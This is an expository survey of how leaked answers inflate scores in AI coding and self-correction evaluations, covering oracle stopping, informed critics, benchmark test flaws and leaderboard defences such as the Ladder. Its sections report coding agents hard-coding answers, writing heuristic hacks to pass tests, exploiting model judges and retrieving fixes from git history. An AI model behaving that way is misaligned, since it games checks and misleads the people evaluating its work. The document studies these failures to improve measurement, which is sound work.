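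### Held-out tests compared with a model judge

EvilGenie, first released in November 2025, tested how well held-out tests detect cheating. Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems, with the visible tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also distinguished hard-coded answers from *heuristic* programs, which solve part of a problem properly and guess the rest, for example by computing answers for small inputs and returning a fixed answer for large ones.

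Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest failures, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Five of the seven hacks were on nine problems with ambiguous or faulty tests. Some of these tests accept only one of several valid answers, which leaves an agent almost no legitimate way to pass. On the 145 clear problems, only two of the nine submissions that failed only held-out tests were hacks. The numbers are small, but they support Khalifa and colleagues' objection.

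Held-out tests also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and held-out test. At least two of its three hard-coded programs on clear problems failed some visible tests, so a search for programs that pass the visible tests but fail the held-out ones would have missed them.

A model judge did better at this job. It read the problem and the finished program, but not the tests, and classified the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the clear problems, GPT-5 missed none of the known cases and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. On the ambiguous problems, each had two false alarms and two misses.

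These results rest on 12 known cases among 308 submissions. Apart from spot checks, Gabor and colleagues reviewed only the submissions that some detector had flagged, so a program that evaded every detector would count as legitimate. Contest programs are also short, and the team notes that other researchers found judges much less reliable on SWE-bench.

Held-out tests would still be necessary even with a perfect judge of cheating, since a program that doesn't cheat is still wrong if it is too slow. But the judge doesn't need the ground truth, so a blind critic could make the same check while the loop is running.

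### Too few tests, or too many alike

Gabor and colleagues held back at most ten tests for any problem. A program that is wrong on one input in ten would pass even ten randomly chosen tests 35% of the time. The obvious remedy is to add tests, as Liu and colleagues did for HumanEval and MBPP in 2023. Their project, EvalPlus, used up to 80 times as many tests as the originals and caught wrong programs that the original tests had passed.

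Adding tests helps less if they resemble the existing ones. EvilGenie's visible and held-out tests came from the same collection, so a guess that worked for one set tended to work for the other. The 900 programs used to develop the C compiler had the same weakness on a larger scale, because another thousand valid programs would not have shown that the compiler accepted invalid ones. A random split makes the gap easier to interpret, but both halves still lack whatever the collection lacks.

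Yu and colleagues looked for such omissions directly. For each SWE-Bench Verified task, they had a model write tests for lines of code that the repair affected but the existing tests never ran. The model then produced plausible but wrong repairs and wrote tests to reject any that still passed. The stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the previously accepted patches and cut the top system's score from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

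Estimates of how many accepted patches are wrong depend heavily on how thoroughly auditors search for faults. UTBoost, a 2025 project that added model-written tests without this targeting, strengthened only 10 of the 500 tasks, while Yu and colleagues strengthened 251. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies. One found that 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong, and the other found that 12.75% of an older agent's patches were wrong but passed. These studies covered different patches, and each could count only the faults its own method could detect.

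Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best system at the time solved under half the tasks, the stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 points on the easier Verified set.

### Requirements that nobody stated

Held-out tests can also fail correct programs. SWE-bench takes its tests from the code change that fixed each bug, and programmers wrote them to confirm that one fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because the audit covered only tasks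 that a strong model had trouble solving.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so any solution that used a different name failed before any tests ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three bugs.

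OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests are too weak. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. For the rest, the model may have guessed a requirement missing from the task description or seen the original fix during training.

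Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, automated the search for unfair tests. Two models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both judged that a reasonable, correct fix could fail the tests. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified as fair or unfair, the pair flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. They then flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. In one flagged task, a date-entry form should not crash when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", but that requirement is not in the description.

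The top 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the disputed requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% then passed. That figure overstates how many patches were correct, because looser tests also let wrong ones through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed, and most of the passing patches they inspected had missed a related case.

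If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 6.6 and 12 points. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores by a similar amount, 14.6 points on average. The two corrections don't cancel out, because one applies to patches that had failed and the other to patches that had passed. The benchmark can reject correct patches and accept wrong ones from the same system, and the size of each error can differ between systems. Wrong human labels distort the scores of labelling programs in the same two ways.

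Repairing the tests involves a tradeoff, because a stricter test catches more faults but also rejects more valid alternatives. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that 45 of the 177 patches one study judged correct were written differently from the developers' own fix, and that some changed a different part of the code. Comparing a program with the reference solution therefore shows where they differ, but someone still has to decide whether the specification allows the difference.

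### Cheap, faithful and hard to fool

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes a more general trade-off. A good check on a coding agent should be easy to run at scale, faithful to what the user wanted, and hard to fool. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wanted. Model judges are also easy to run at scale and can assess more of what the user wanted, but a strong coding agent can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful to what the user wanted and hard to fool, but they cost too much to use on every program.

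In the team's experiments with web pages, a model trained with judges that scored its code and screenshots learned to exploit them by writing longer and longer code, which raised its scores. Another judge scored what happened when a script clicked and typed through the page in a browser. This judge did not reward the extra length, and the model trained with it did better on test tasks.

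## Ways the correct answers reach the critic

Held-out answers can affect a score in at least six ways, most of which can happen without any intent to cheat. A researcher may end the loop once a problem is solved to save computation, or print a full error message because it is easier to read.

| Leak | What gets through | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle stopping | a right-or-wrong verdict after each round | the loop can't break a program that is already right |
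| Error messages from scoring tests | failing inputs and their correct outputs | the writer can fit the program to the tests that score it |
| Reference solution in the critic's prompt | parts of the solution, as hints | the score includes knowledge that a blind critic lacks |
| Choosing the best revision by held-out score | which draft did best | a problem counts as solved if any draft was right |
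| Tuning prompts on held-out results | what worked on the scoring problems | the prompts fit those problems |
| Answers in readable files | the answer or the official fix | the agent can copy instead of solving |

Choosing the best revision using the correct answers happens after the loop ends, so the answers don't reach the writer or critic. It is on the list because it inflates the score in the same way as oracle stopping.

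### Oracle stopping

Oracle stopping looks harmless because a verdict of "wrong" contains no hint about the repair. Much of its effect comes from the programs that were already right. Let $a$ be the share of programs that are right before a round, $c$ the chance that the round fixes a wrong program, and $b$ the chance that it breaks a right one. The right programs after the round are those that stayed right plus those that the round fixed:

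$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)c.$$

Accuracy stops changing when the round breaks as many programs as it fixes, so that $ab = (1-a)c$. This gives the limit $a^* = c/(b+c)$. Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by $1-b-c$, so after $t$ rounds

$$a_t = a^* + (1-b-c)^t\,(a_0 - a^*).$$

With oracle stopping, a right program leaves the loop and no later round can touch it. That sets $b$ to zero, and the formula becomes

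$$a_t = 1 - (1-a_0)(1-c)^t.$$

Suppose 80% of the first programs are right, and each round fixes 15% of the wrong programs and breaks 5% of the right ones.

| Round | Blind loop | Oracle stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 77.0% | 89.6% |
| Limit | 75.0% | 100% |

In the blind loop, this critic makes the programs worse on average every round, because they start above the 75% that the loop tends towards. With oracle stopping, the same critic seems to add almost ten points. Any critic with $c$ above zero will look useful under this rule, even one whose suggestions are random and only occasionally fix a program.

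Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived the same recurrence in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and tested it on eight models and eight datasets, though not on every combination. The paper builds on the group's earlier *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which split self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. They estimated the rates of both from a single round, and the accuracy they predicted for the next few rounds closely matched what they measured. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of starting answers that ranged from 0% to 100% right. Accuracy ended up at the same level each time, so even when every starting answer was right, self-correction made a good share of them wrong.

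With oracle stopping, accuracy rose well above the blind limit. The formula's limit of 100% should not be taken literally for hard problems, because the formula assumes that every wrong answer has some chance of being fixed. If a model cannot solve a problem at all, repeatedly rejecting its answers will not change that.

### The same method with and without labels

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could correct their own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two of these papers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop correcting. One was the Reflexion paper, which had itself objected to the ground-truth tests in Self-Debug. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this stopping rule on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions)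 and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), allowing up to two rounds of correction. Without the rule, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and questions | First answer | Corrected, with labels | Corrected, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
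| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The labels turned a loss into a gain in all six rows. Some of the differences amount to only a few questions, since GPT-4 answered just 200 from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA. The GPT-3.5 results on GSM8K cover all 1,319 test problems. Without labels, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of them, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

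On multiple-choice questions, the verdict also helps the model eliminate options. With five options per question, as in CommonSenseQA, picking at random among those not yet rejected would fix a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total. That would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with two rounds of self-criticism. Elimination is much less useful for generated programs, which can be wrong in countless ways, but stopping protects correct programs as well as it protects correct answers.

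*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately on four-option mathematics questions. After a model's first answer, the researchers told it whether the answer was right and asked it to reconsider. This raised accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over reconsidering without being told. Two weaker models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B, corrected only about 17% of the answers they were told were wrong, while guessing among the other three options would have corrected 33%. The feedback helped them mainly because they kept at least 97% of their right answers. A model told that its answer is right will still sometimes change it, so putting the verdict in the prompt protects right answers slightly less than ending the loop does.

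A paper can report results from oracle stopping without misleading readers, as Gou and colleagues did. They tested their tool-using critic with and without the oracle, and used an asterisk to mark the oracle results, for which the critic corrected only wrong answers. For ChatGPT's programs on GSM8K, the oracle doubled the gain from 5.7 to 11.4 points. On SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems, the older text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points without the oracle and gained 7.0 with it. A reader who saw only the oracle result would conclude that the critic helped this model.

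### Error messages that contain the answers

When a failed assertion comes from a scoring test, its message can reveal part of the answer key to the writer. Suppose the executor had run the archive's held-out line containing the file number "12/88/1034" and returned "expected 2019-06-09, got 1034-88-12". The writer could make the slash pattern reject impossible months, which would also fix similar lines, or it could return 2019-06-09 for any line containing that file number, which would fix nothing else. Either change would raise the score by the same amount.

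For a labelling program, the equivalent is a list of the items it got wrong. If there are only two labels, such as "relevant" and "not relevant", the full list reveals every correct label, because the listed items must have the other label and the rest are already right.

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) varied how many of the scoring tests the code-writing model could learn from. It gave each model up to ten rounds of feedback on the BigCodeBench tasks and counted a task as solved if the program passed all the task's tests in any round.

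| Model | Compiler messages only | Plus results of first three tests | Plus results of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 60.3% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 60.5% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4% | 56.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2% | 37.7% | 37.5% |

GPT-4 solved another 10.2% of the tasks when it received results from all the tests. Part of this gain could come from real debugging, since more tests expose more faults, and part from fitting the code to the particular values in the messages. Separating the two would require tests that were not used in the loop. The scores in the middle column are not blind either, because the tasks have 5.6 tests on average, so the first three are more than half of the tests that decide the score.

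DeepSeek-Coder gained nothing from the additional tests. A leak raises a model's score only if the model can use it, so the same flawed setup can inflate a strong model's score and barely change a weak one's. Leaks therefore distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores.

### A critic with the reference solution

Some researchers put the correct program or answer in the critic's prompt and instruct the critic not to reveal it. This *informed critic* can compare the writer's attempt with the solution instead of looking for faults unaided, so its feedback depends on the ground truth even if it never reveals the solution.

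ConvCodeWorld has a critic of this kind, which simulates an expert programmer. GPT-4o reads the writer's code alongside the reference code and describes the changes needed. After one round of this advice, GPT-4's score rose from 46.0% to 70.0%. With up to ten rounds and compiler messages, the much weaker CodeLlama 7B went from 21.8% to 61.7%, more than GPT-4o solved on its first attempt. Han and colleagues conclude that weak models with enough feedback can outperform strong ones without it. The results support this, but the critic giving the feedback had seen the reference code.

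To test whether the critic was passing on the reference code, they used a *canary*, a phrase whose appearance in the output reveals a leak. The critic's prompt labels the reference as "ground truth code", so they counted how often the feedback mentioned that term. It appeared in 51.1% of the feedback from GPT-4, 31.4% from GPT-4 Turbo and 2.5% from GPT-4o, which is one reason they chose GPT-4o. Almost none of the feedback from any of the three included corrected code.

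They also gave the writer the reference code itself. With it, GPT-4 reached 97.9%, compared with 70.0% with advice, and GPT-4o reached 79.7%, compared with 68.5%. They take the two results together as evidence that exposure to the correct code did not drive the improvement.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that the critic rarely copied the reference or referred to it by name. A comment such as "group the rows by month before you sort them" contains no canary and no code, yet it may reveal the one idea the writer was missing. The canary can also produce false positives, because a critic may mention the ground truth without disclosing anything in it. Measuring how much of the 24-point gain depended on the reference would have required running the same critic with the same instructions but without the reference code.

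### Masking the final answer

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studied mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, filtered the critic's feedback instead of relying on the critic to withhold the answer. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, received the correct answer and, for some datasets, a full worked solution. If the complete final answer appeared in its feedback, a pattern-matching script replaced it with "[masked]".

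The script does not mask intermediate steps, which keeps the feedback readable but exposes most of the solution. In one task, the model has to multiply two five-digit numbers, and the worked solution splits this into smaller multiplications and additions. The script could leave every partial product in the feedback and mask only their sum. It would also miss an answer expressed in another form, such as "half of 84" for 42.

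With the advice, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, after up to ten attempts. That was 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. The scores without advice also benefited from oracle stopping, because the model retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its accuracy could not fall.

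### What the critic knew, and how much it helped

Giving the critic the correct answer in its prompt does not always raise the score by much. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had one model attempt a problem while another, the "teacher", commented on each failed attempt without giving the answer away. The first model had up to ten attempts, and the session ended once it got one right. In one set of experiments, they paired four Gemma 4 models in every combination and varied what the teacher knew.

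The four kinds of problem were competition mathematics (Omni-MATH), contest programming (Codeforces), puzzles about unfamiliar languages (Linguini), and grid puzzles with a hidden rule (ARC-AGI-1). The table gives the share of problems solved by each attempt, averaged over attempts one to ten.

| Problems | Teacher without the answer | Teacher with the final answer | Teacher with the full solution |
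|---|---|---|---|
| Linguini | 0.151 | 0.331 | – |
| Omni-MATH | 0.428 | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.303 | 0.328 | – |
| Codeforces | 0.547 | – | 0.556 |

On the language puzzles, the share solved within ten attempts rose from 0.195 to 0.463 when the teacher had the answer. Cupiał and colleagues suggest that having the answer helps when the teacher could not work out the correction alone. These puzzles are such a case, since even the strongest models in the study rarely solved them on the first attempt.

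Another explanation for the small gain on Codeforces is that the teacher there already received details of the first test the program failed. That test came from the same set, up to 16 per problem, that decided whether the program was correct. The comparison is between a teacher with part of the answer key and one that also has the reference solution, so it doesn't show that a reference solution would be of little use to a blind critic.

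A separate audit checked the mathematics and language tasks for direct leaks. A language model read the solution, the failed attempt and the teacher's message, and judged whether the message gave away confidential information that made the problem trivial. It flagged at most 5% of any teacher's messages, and the fewest when the teacher had no answer.

The 5% figure applies to single messages, and a session with ten attempts contains nine teacher messages. If each message had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, 37% of full-length sessions would contain at least one leak. The true share is probably much lower, because most teachers leaked less than this and many sessions ended early. But the audit counted only blatant leaks. A teacher with access to the answer can point to the exact rule the model has misread without revealing anything an auditor would flag, and this may account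 for much of the gain on the language puzzles.

### Choosing the best revision afterwards

A blind loop's score is still inflated if someone scores every draft and reports the best one for each problem. The earlier four-round example has five drafts of each program. The chance that all five are wrong is $(1-a_0)(1-c)^4$, or 10.4%, so at least one is right for 89.6% of the problems. This equals the score under oracle stopping, because both methods count a problem as solved if any draft was right. The last draft, which the user of a blind loop would receive, is right for only 77.0%.

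Research agents that train machine-learning models face the same choice on a larger scale. They compare candidate models on a validation set, which they may use freely, and competition organisers score the final choice on a separate test set. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final entry from the same candidates by test score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This difference measures how much an agent loses by having to choose without the test results. A score that includes it depends on information the agent would not have on a new problem.

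### Leaks through the developer

Held-out results can also reach the critic through the person who writes its prompt. A developer runs the loop, reads the score, rewrites the prompt and runs the loop again. The final prompt then depends on what worked on the held-out problems, even though no single run contains a leak.

The wording of the feedback prompt can greatly affect measured accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts with Llama 2 on the same 200 GSM8K problems and published all three results. After one round, accuracy was 43.5%, 46.5% and 58.0%. Reporting only the best prompt would have made self-correction look 14.5 points better than reporting only the worst, although Llama 2 scored 62.0% without correction. With GPT-4 Turbo, the three prompts gave 88.0%, 90.0% and 91.0%, a difference of six problems between the best and worst. A developer who chose the best prompt from those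 results might be relying on little more than chance.

Yang and colleagues show why prompts have this effect. Asking "Are you sure?" made Llama 3 8B abandon right answers more often, which raised $b$ and pushed the limit $c/(b+c)$ below the model's starting accuracy on GSM8K. They suggest trying several prompts and keeping the one with the highest limit. This is sensible if the developer estimates the limit on separate problems. Estimating $b$ and $c$ requires knowing which answers are right, so doing it on the scoring problems would be a leak.

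A prompt can also favour the critic without containing anything from the held-out set. Self-Refine reported that self-correction raised scores from 44.0% to 67.0% on a task that asks for text containing a list of given concepts. Huang and colleagues found that the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they added those instructions to the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without self-correction and 75.1% with it. The original gain came mostly from a clearer description of the task.

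### Answers in files the agent can read

Coding agents can search their environment for the answer. In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, the agent gets a copy of a software project from just before a bug was fixed. The projects use Git, which stores each saved version of the code as a *commit*. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public copies in SWE-Bench Pro can still contain commits made after the fix. The working files are the old ones, but the agent can print the fix with an ordinary command such as `git log -p`.

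This differs from a model having seen the fix in its training data, because the agent can find the answer during the test. It is also easier to measure. The paper proposes running the agent once in the original environment and once in a copy with the same files but without the later commits. If the agent was not using the later commits, the two scores should differ only by chance.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites results from another team's repair of the benchmark. When that team blocked the leak, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Some results would change in each direction anyway because agents behave differently from run to run, but chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers.

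Agents can also find answers outside the Git history. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) collects reports of agents finding solutions in the files that describe a task, copying the grader's answers, and looking up fixes on the web. In one report, the coding company Cursor found that a leading model had retrieved the existing fix in most of the tasks it solved, and that the model's score fell substantially once Cursor blocked access to the Git history and the web. In a labelling task, a critic can see the answers if someone leaves the column of human labels in the data file.

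Some teams leave the answers in place but forbid agents from looking them up. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that turned off web access and the commands `git log` and `git show`. For agents whose settings didn't allow this, the team searched the record of each run afterwards and counted a success as a failure if either command appeared. This rule penalises an agent that used the commands only to see how the code had developed, as programmers normally do. It also misses an agent that reaches the later commits with a different command.

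### When an informed critic is the right choice

There are good reasons to give a critic the answer. A simulated tutor should have it because real tutors normally have the answer key, and the purpose of tutoring is for the student to learn. A critic that sees the answer can also produce examples of good feedback for one that doesn't to imitate, as in the first stage of CTRL's training.

A critic that has seen the correct answer can also stand in for a human expert. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for experts to correct a model, which are sending it a message and editing its answer directly so that it continues from the edit. Using people for every model and dataset would have been slow, so in most of the experiments GPT-5 mini read the correct answer and wrote the corrections, and a further step removed any mention of the answer. After nine corrections,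 Qwen2.5 7B had solved 46.0% of the GPQA questions with messages and 69.1% with edits. The feedback for both methods came from the same access to the answer, so the comparison is informative, although neither percentage shows what the model could do without help.

The same reasoning applies to oracle verdicts. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports results with these verdicts in a separate table to study how well models correct an error once they know there is one. On a set of contest mathematics problems, Qwen 7B rose from 37.5% to 77.5% with one correction method and to 45.0% with another. Both methods had the oracle, so their scores can be compared directly. A majority vote over ten answers reached 60.0% without any verdicts, so comparing it with the 77.5% would mix the benefit of the method with the benefit of the oracle.

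Researchers also give critics the correct answers to estimate how much a better critic could achieve. Cupiał and colleagues call their experiments with teachers that see the answers "upper-bound ablations", and they also ran retry controls without a teacher. The bound is loose because more information does not guarantee better advice. On Omni-MATH, teachers with full solutions did slightly worse than teachers with only the final answer. A strong critic without the answers might well outperform a weak critic that has them.

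Scores from critics that had access to the correct answers need to be labeled as such. Whether a leak undermines a conclusion also depends on whether the claim is that feedback helps or that models fail to use it. Jiang and colleagues set out to show that models often fail to use good feedback, and found that all their models scored below the accuracy they should have reached by following it. Hints that gave away too much would have raised the scores, so the leak makes that finding more convincing. The same scores would be poor evidence that a critic without the answers can help.

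## How much repeated feedback inflates a score

Some leaks give a critic the whole solution, while others reveal only a score or a single "no". We can calculate how much these smaller leaks can raise the final score, which depends on how much information the scoring tests return and how many test cases there are.

### Picking the best of fifty programs

Suppose a loop writes 50 programs that are each right on half of all possible inputs, and a researcher scores them on the same 100 test cases. Each program passes 50 cases on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. If the programs make independent mistakes, the best of the 50 will score about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, or 61%. On new inputs it will be right half the time, like the other 49. This overestimate is called *selection bias*, and it occurs even if the writer and critic never see a test result.

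| Equally good programs | Average best score, 100 cases | Average best score, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 50 | 61% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 55% |

The bias is smaller when programs make the same mistakes. If all 50 failed on the same cases, they would have the same score, and none could come out ahead by luck. Successive repairs of one program tend to keep most of the same mistakes, so selection should inflate a repair loop's score less than the table suggests. But a loop that receives its scores can build on its lucky results.

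### Counting the bits

In a loop with feedback, each program depends on the scores of earlier ones, so the usual statistics for a fixed list of programs don't apply directly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem by counting the programs that the loop could end with. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies the same argument to AI agents.

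Start with one program, chosen before anyone looks at the test set. Let $s$ be its chance of being right on a new case and $\hat{s}$ its score on $n$ test cases. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how often an average of independent values between 0 and 1 lands far from its expected value:

$$P(|\hat{s} - s| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose the loop receives $B$ bits of feedback, such as $B$ pass-or-fail answers. There are at most $2^B$ possible sequences of answers. If nothing else about the test set reaches the loop, each sequence leads to one final program. In principle, someone could write out all these programs before opening the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them.

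The *union bound* covers the whole list. It states that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The probability that any program on the list has a score off by $\varepsilon$ or more is therefore at most $2^B \cdot 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{B \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

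With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final program's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true success rate. For 1,000 test cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the limits are:

| Bits received | Example | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no feedback | 4.3 points |
| 10 | ten pass/fail answers | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 100 pass/fail answers, or ten exact scores | 19.1 points |
| 1,000 | one list of which cases failed | 59.0 points |

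An exact score on 1,000 cases can take 1,001 values, so it carries up to about 10 bits of information. Ten such scores can therefore carry about as much information as 100 pass/fail answers. Oracle stopping returns a verdict on every unsolved problem, so on a benchmark of 1,000 problems it can use up the allowance in the table's last row in one round.

These figures are upper bounds for a loop that uses each bit of feedback in the most misleading way possible. Most loops use at least some of the feedback to find real improvements. Even when a loop only selects among programs, the bound is well above the typical result. With the 50 programs in place of $2^B$ and 100 test cases, the formula gives 19.5 points, compared with an average bias of 11.

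The bound also depends on assumptions that are easy to violate. The test cases must be independent draws from the population the score is meant to describe. A thousand passages from ten search topics are not independent, because a program that misreads one topic may get a hundred passages wrong at once. The model's random choices must be fixed without reference to the test set, and the model must not have seen the test set in training, since $B$ would not include information gained in those ways. $B$ must also include what the developer learned from earlier scores while rewriting the prompts.

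### Recovering labels from a single number

A single summary score can reveal individual labels. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) showed this for AUC, a common score for programs that rate how likely each case is to be positive. AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive case gets the higher rating.

Suppose a contestant rates four cases 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the organisers report an AUC of 0.75, meaning that the positive case is rated higher in 75% of the positive-negative pairs. One positive and three negatives, or the reverse, would make three pairs, which can't give 0.75. There must be two of each, which makes four pairs, with the positive case rated higher in three. This happens only if the cases rated 0.5 and 0.9 are positive and the other two are negative, so the contestant can now submit a perfect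 answer.

In a larger example, a contestant knows that 100 cases contain 45 negatives and 55 positives, and receives an AUC of 0.985. There are 2,475 pairs of a negative and a positive, so at most 37 can be in the wrong order. If any of the seven lowest-rated cases were positive, it would be rated below at least 38 negatives, which exceeds that limit. All seven must therefore be negative, and by the same reasoning the 17 highest-rated cases must be positive. The score carries only about 11 bits, but it determines 24 labels because the contestant's ratings were already nearly right.

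This version of the attack requires knowing the exact number of positives and negatives. A more general version considers every labelling that fits the score, so it is practical only for very small test sets. Whitehill tried it on 16 cases and proved that the number of fitting labellings grows exponentially with the size of the set.

### The Ladder

An organiser can limit the leak by reporting less. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that changes only when a submission is clearly better than the previous best. In terms of scores, the algorithm is:

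```
ladder(tests, step):
    best = none
    for each submitted program c:
        s = score(c, tests)
        if best is none or s > best + step:
            best = s, rounded to a multiple of step
        report best
```

If the step is two points and the best score so far is 70%, a contestant whose program scores 71.5% sees "70%" and can't tell whether it did slightly better or much worse than the best. If the program scores 73.4%, the contestant sees "74%".

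This helps because the answers take fewer bits to describe. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the reported score can improve only about 1/step times, however many programs people submit. A list of when each improvement came and what the new score was describes the whole history of answers. For 1,000 submissions and a step of five points, Blum and Hardt's formula gives at most about 360 bits. Reporting an exact score for each of those submissions on a 1,000-case test set would take almost 10,000 bits. But 360 bits is still a lot for a small test set, and the guarantee becomes useful only with many thousands of cases.

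"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" tests its method, the Ladder, against an attack that requires no skill at prediction. The attacker submits random yes-or-no labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission matches the hidden scoring labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. In a simulation with 4,000 scoring labels, the attacker's score on an ordinary leaderboard rose steadily, while accuracy on other labels stayed at 50%. The score on the Ladder rose only slightly. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard, so honest contestants would have lost little.

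The version in these experiments requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between two programs' scores, so nobody has to guess a suitable step in advance.

The protection weakens if one contestant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the number of test cases needed to keep the error small grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A group of AI agents that share their results would have the same advantage if each had its own Ladder. Using a single Ladder for the whole group would remove that advantage.

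### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called Thresholdout, for someone who has a visible set of cases and wants to check now and then that results on it are real. It needs a second set, the *holdout*, drawn from the same population:

```
thresholdout(visible, holdout, threshold, budget):
    for each submitted program c:
        if budget < 1: stop answering
        gap = |score(c, holdout) - score(c, visible)|
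        if gap > threshold + noise:
            budget = budget - 1
            report score(c, holdout) + fresh noise
        else:
            report score(c, visible)
```

If the two scores are close, the algorithm returns the visible score. The contestant could already calculate that score, so they learn only that the program has not overfitted by much. If the scores differ, the algorithm returns the holdout score with random noise added and uses up part of the budget. The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, meaning that replacing any one holdout case would barely change the probability of any answer. A contestant therefore can't learn enough about particular cases to tune a program to them.

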